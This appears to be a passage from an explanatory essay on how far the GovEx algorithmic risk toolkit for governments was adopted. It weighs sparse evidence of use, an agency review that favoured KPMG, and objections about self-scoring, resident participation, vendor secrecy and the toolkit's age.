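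The queues show that people were interested, but the workshop was one item in a one-day programme. If GovEx is right about how long Part 1 takes, the participants probably didn't finish an assessment. Neither article reports any ratings or any change in how New York evaluates teachers.

In February 2019, McKinney described a second case. A large mid-Atlantic city had held an internal meeting about the toolkit and planned to use it for two projects, one on housing and one on public health. Her account of the meeting is firsthand, but the projects had not yet started. She withheld the city's name for privacy, which makes it hard for anyone else to find out whether the city followed its plan.

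The two cities that had made their own copies of the toolkit were further along and already using it on projects. McKinney is again the only source. She was repeating what the cities had told her team, and she named neither the cities nor the projects. She also mentioned a "tremendous amount of positive feedback" from events in 2018, but people at an event can only give a first impression.

GovEx hoped to work through live projects with cities during 2019, but nobody appears to have published results from any such work. In June, probably of that year, McKinney and Nicklin presented the toolkit at a breakfast forum co-hosted by REI Systems, a technology contractor. The company's account of the talk describes algorithms that had caused embarrassment for their owners, but it gives no example of an agency that had used the toolkit.

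The US Agency for Global Media, which oversees government-funded broadcasters such as Voice of America, is the only federal agency known to have examined the toolkit. Its IT risk staff compared the toolkit with methods from the consulting firms Deloitte and KPMG while preparing for spending on AI in the 2020 budget year. Moore's draft review sets out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, privacy and accountability, but does not rate the toolkit against them. There is no sign that the staff tried the toolkit on an algorithm.

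Moore recommended KPMG instead. The firm could assess the agency's AI systems, using a framework with 17 categories, 78 risks and 106 controls, and help write its agreements with vendors. Moore's only stated reason for approaching KPMG was that the agency already had a contract with it, so the recommendation doesn't show that KPMG's method is better. Moore also recommended that the agency consider training a technician to do the same work, and that it run a training programme for the whole agency. The choice of KPMG suggests a weakness of free toolkits, which is that an agency still has to supply the staff and the time, and may find it easier to pay a firm it already employs.

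One use of the toolkit led to a public result, which was another toolkit rather than an assessment of an algorithm. A team at the University of Washington's eScience Institute took ideas for questions from the GovEx toolkit and others when it wrote its Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for community groups in Seattle.

There is some indirect evidence that practitioners at least came across the GovEx toolkit. In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023) analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits, including the GovEx toolkit, chosen from 57 candidates found in 2021. They wanted toolkits with some indication of use and dropped seven candidates that seemed to have little. However, they could not confirm how widely each toolkit had been adopted, and relied on signs such as search rankings and practitioners' lists of resources, which do not show whether anyone completed the worksheet.

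The OECD's catalogue of AI tools lists the toolkit but no use cases for it. This is weak evidence that the toolkit goes unused, because the catalogue relies on users to submit use cases and a busy city has little reason to do so. A city that used the toolkit to drop a bad project might also prefer not to publicize it. Nobody appears to have published a completed worksheet, or a study of whether teams that use the toolkit choose better measures to reduce risk or end up with fairer algorithms.

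### Objections, and how far the replies go

**Agencies use the toolkit voluntarily and score themselves.** The people who rate an algorithm are often the ones who want it. For example, a manager who has promised the mayor a launch in March has a reason to rate doubtful data as only a medium risk.

The makers' best reply is that they meant only to start a conversation, not to police anyone. And if a form is compulsory, staff may fill it in just to get it out of the way.

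But a conversation only helps if people say what they think. Wong and colleagues note that toolkits built around team discussion depend on the team being able to agree, and that people with different ethical views may feel pressure to stay silent. An analyst who thinks the data are unfair may not want to contradict the manager who writes her appraisal. A team could reduce this pressure by having each member write down a rating before the meeting, and by sending the ratings to someone outside the project.

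The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* is clearer about who is responsible. Ideally, an identifiable person, the AI governance officer, leads the risk team, and senior leaders set how much risk the organisation will tolerate. Nicklin named no such limit, so a project team using the GovEx toolkit can decide what is acceptable after seeing its own ratings. That is harder when leaders set the limit beforehand, but they are not an independent check because they work for the same organisation.

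**The word "risk" can shift attention to the agency.** The GovEx toolkit describes itself as a risk management framework for governments. Wong and colleagues argue that the language of harm focuses on the people affected by a system, whereas the language of risk focuses on what might go wrong for the organisation. REI Systems' account of the breakfast talk, for example, presents the toolkit as a way to keep an agency "in the headlines for only the right reasons". An agency concerned with headlines could overlook harms that probably won't be reported, such as a family wrongly losing a month of food assistance.

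This criticism is justified for the way people have promoted the toolkit but less so for Part 1, which requires a team to consider how many residents an algorithm affects. And fear of bad publicity may persuade an official who would ignore an appeal to ethics.

**The toolkit doesn't require affected residents to take part.** GovEx lists "stakeholders" among the people who can help, but a team could include them just by inviting the head of another department. The essay in Brink News, however, calls for stakeholders "of all classes, colors, and motivations".

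Wong and colleagues credit the toolkit for looking beyond the people who build the technology, but say it offers little guidance on the office politics of bringing such a mixed group together. They also quote a mitigation that calls for "power-aware" engagement with the community, and object that it doesn't explain how to become aware of power or who should do the work. They cite a different toolkit for the quotation, probably by mistake, because the sentence before it names the GovEx one.

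Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) gives residents a much larger role. It is for organisations without large technical teams, which assess a system mainly by talking to the people it is most likely to affect. They should start as early as possible, ideally while the project is still an idea. In the inspection example, tenants might warn the city that landlords punish people who complain, and the city could then rethink the project before buying anything. The city would still need an analyst to measure the score's errors, because tenants couldn't tell it whether the score misses dangerous flats twice as often in one district as in another.

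The Seattle project shows how much work participation takes. The university team consulted the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington and two community organisations, Densho and CAIR-WA. It had planned a checklist for policymakers and activists, but dropped it because it couldn't expect activists who knew very little about government technology to answer complex questions. Instead, it wrote questions for activists to ask officials. A city that simply gave residents the GovEx worksheet would probably have the same trouble. It might do better to have officials fill in the worksheet and let residents question the answers.

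Three panels of community members also reviewed the Seattle toolkit, but the team did not have time to meet every group, and those it met had conflicting priorities. The team acknowledged that some voices had more influence than others.

Residents may also reject the whole project. The Seattle team believed that people would have reason to distrust surveillance technology even if it made no mistakes. GovEx, by contrast, assumed that governments will inevitably use algorithms. A low rating for technical error will not satisfy a resident who doesn't want facial recognition in her neighbourhood, and a team should be ready to hear that objection before it discusses ratings.

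**Vendors may withhold information.** A vendor's representative can be useful in the meeting but has an interest in low risk ratings, and may refuse to discuss how the product works. Nicklin's answer was to treat an algorithm as riskier when the agency can't see the code, so that a vendor gains nothing by staying silent. This works well before the city has signed a contract, but afterwards the high rating only shows that the city has already bought a risky product.

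The contract is therefore the best place to deal with secrecy. Moore wanted KPMG's help with service-level agreements, which set out what a supplier must deliver. A city could use one to require the test results and records of past decisions that its team will need for Part 1. But GovEx's list of people to involve doesn't include procurement officers, who could insist on this. A city should include them before it asks for bids.

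Wong and colleagues cite *Building Trustworthy AI Solutions* (Crockett, Gerber and colleagues, 2021), a study of 77 AI ethics toolkits, many of which lacked the instructions or training that would help people adopt them. The study found that guidelines and toolkits had seen limited use in practice, mainly because people lacked knowledge, skills and resources. It focused mostly on small and medium-sized businesses, but a small town with one data analyst is in much the same position.

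To help users, the toolkit's makers ran workshops, and GovEx said on its podcast that anyone who needed assistance could write in. GovEx also planned to include the toolkit in its training courses in 2019. The documents may still be too hard for some readers. The Seattle team thought many of the toolkits it consulted were aimed at technical audiences, though it didn't say which toolkits.

### The toolkit since 2018

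Nicklin told Government Technology in 2018 that the toolkit's makers were discussing next steps, which might include studying how other sectors handle bias. A few months later, McKinney wrote that they had many ideas for improving the toolkit and that Mo Johnson, who led a data ethics project at the volunteer group Data for Democracy, would join them. There is no sign that they ever replaced the beta with a finished version.

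The Institut du Numérique Responsable still lists the toolkit in its online directory of resources on responsible technology, and checked the link to the toolkit's website on 15 August 2026. The listing doesn't mean that anyone maintains the documents, so a city should assume that the advice dates from 2018.

Much of that advice still applies, because old arrest records are still biased. The toolkit is harder to apply to the chatbots that many offices now use. An algorithm that scores defendants gives each one a number, which an analyst can later compare with what happened. A chatbot might give one resident the wrong deadline for an appeal and the next resident the right one, depending on how each worded the question. A team would have to work out for itself how to count such errors and whom they affect.

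A city can fix this itself without waiting for GovEx. The toolkit's Creative Commons licence lets anyone adapt it and publish the result if they credit the makers. A city could add questions about chatbots, a role for procurement staff and a rule about who makes the final decision.

GovEx, now the Bloomberg Center for Government Excellence, has moved on to broader work on AI. In its 2023 annual report, GovEx said it had recruited more than 500 local government leaders to City AI Connect, a network for officials interested in AI. In its 2024 impact report, it argued that governments must improve their most basic data practices before they can adopt AI safely, which is close to the toolkit's concern with where data come from. Most of GovEx's advisers are former government officials, who help cities change how they manage and use data. A city today will probably find it easier to get this kind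 of advice from GovEx than help with a worksheet from 2018.
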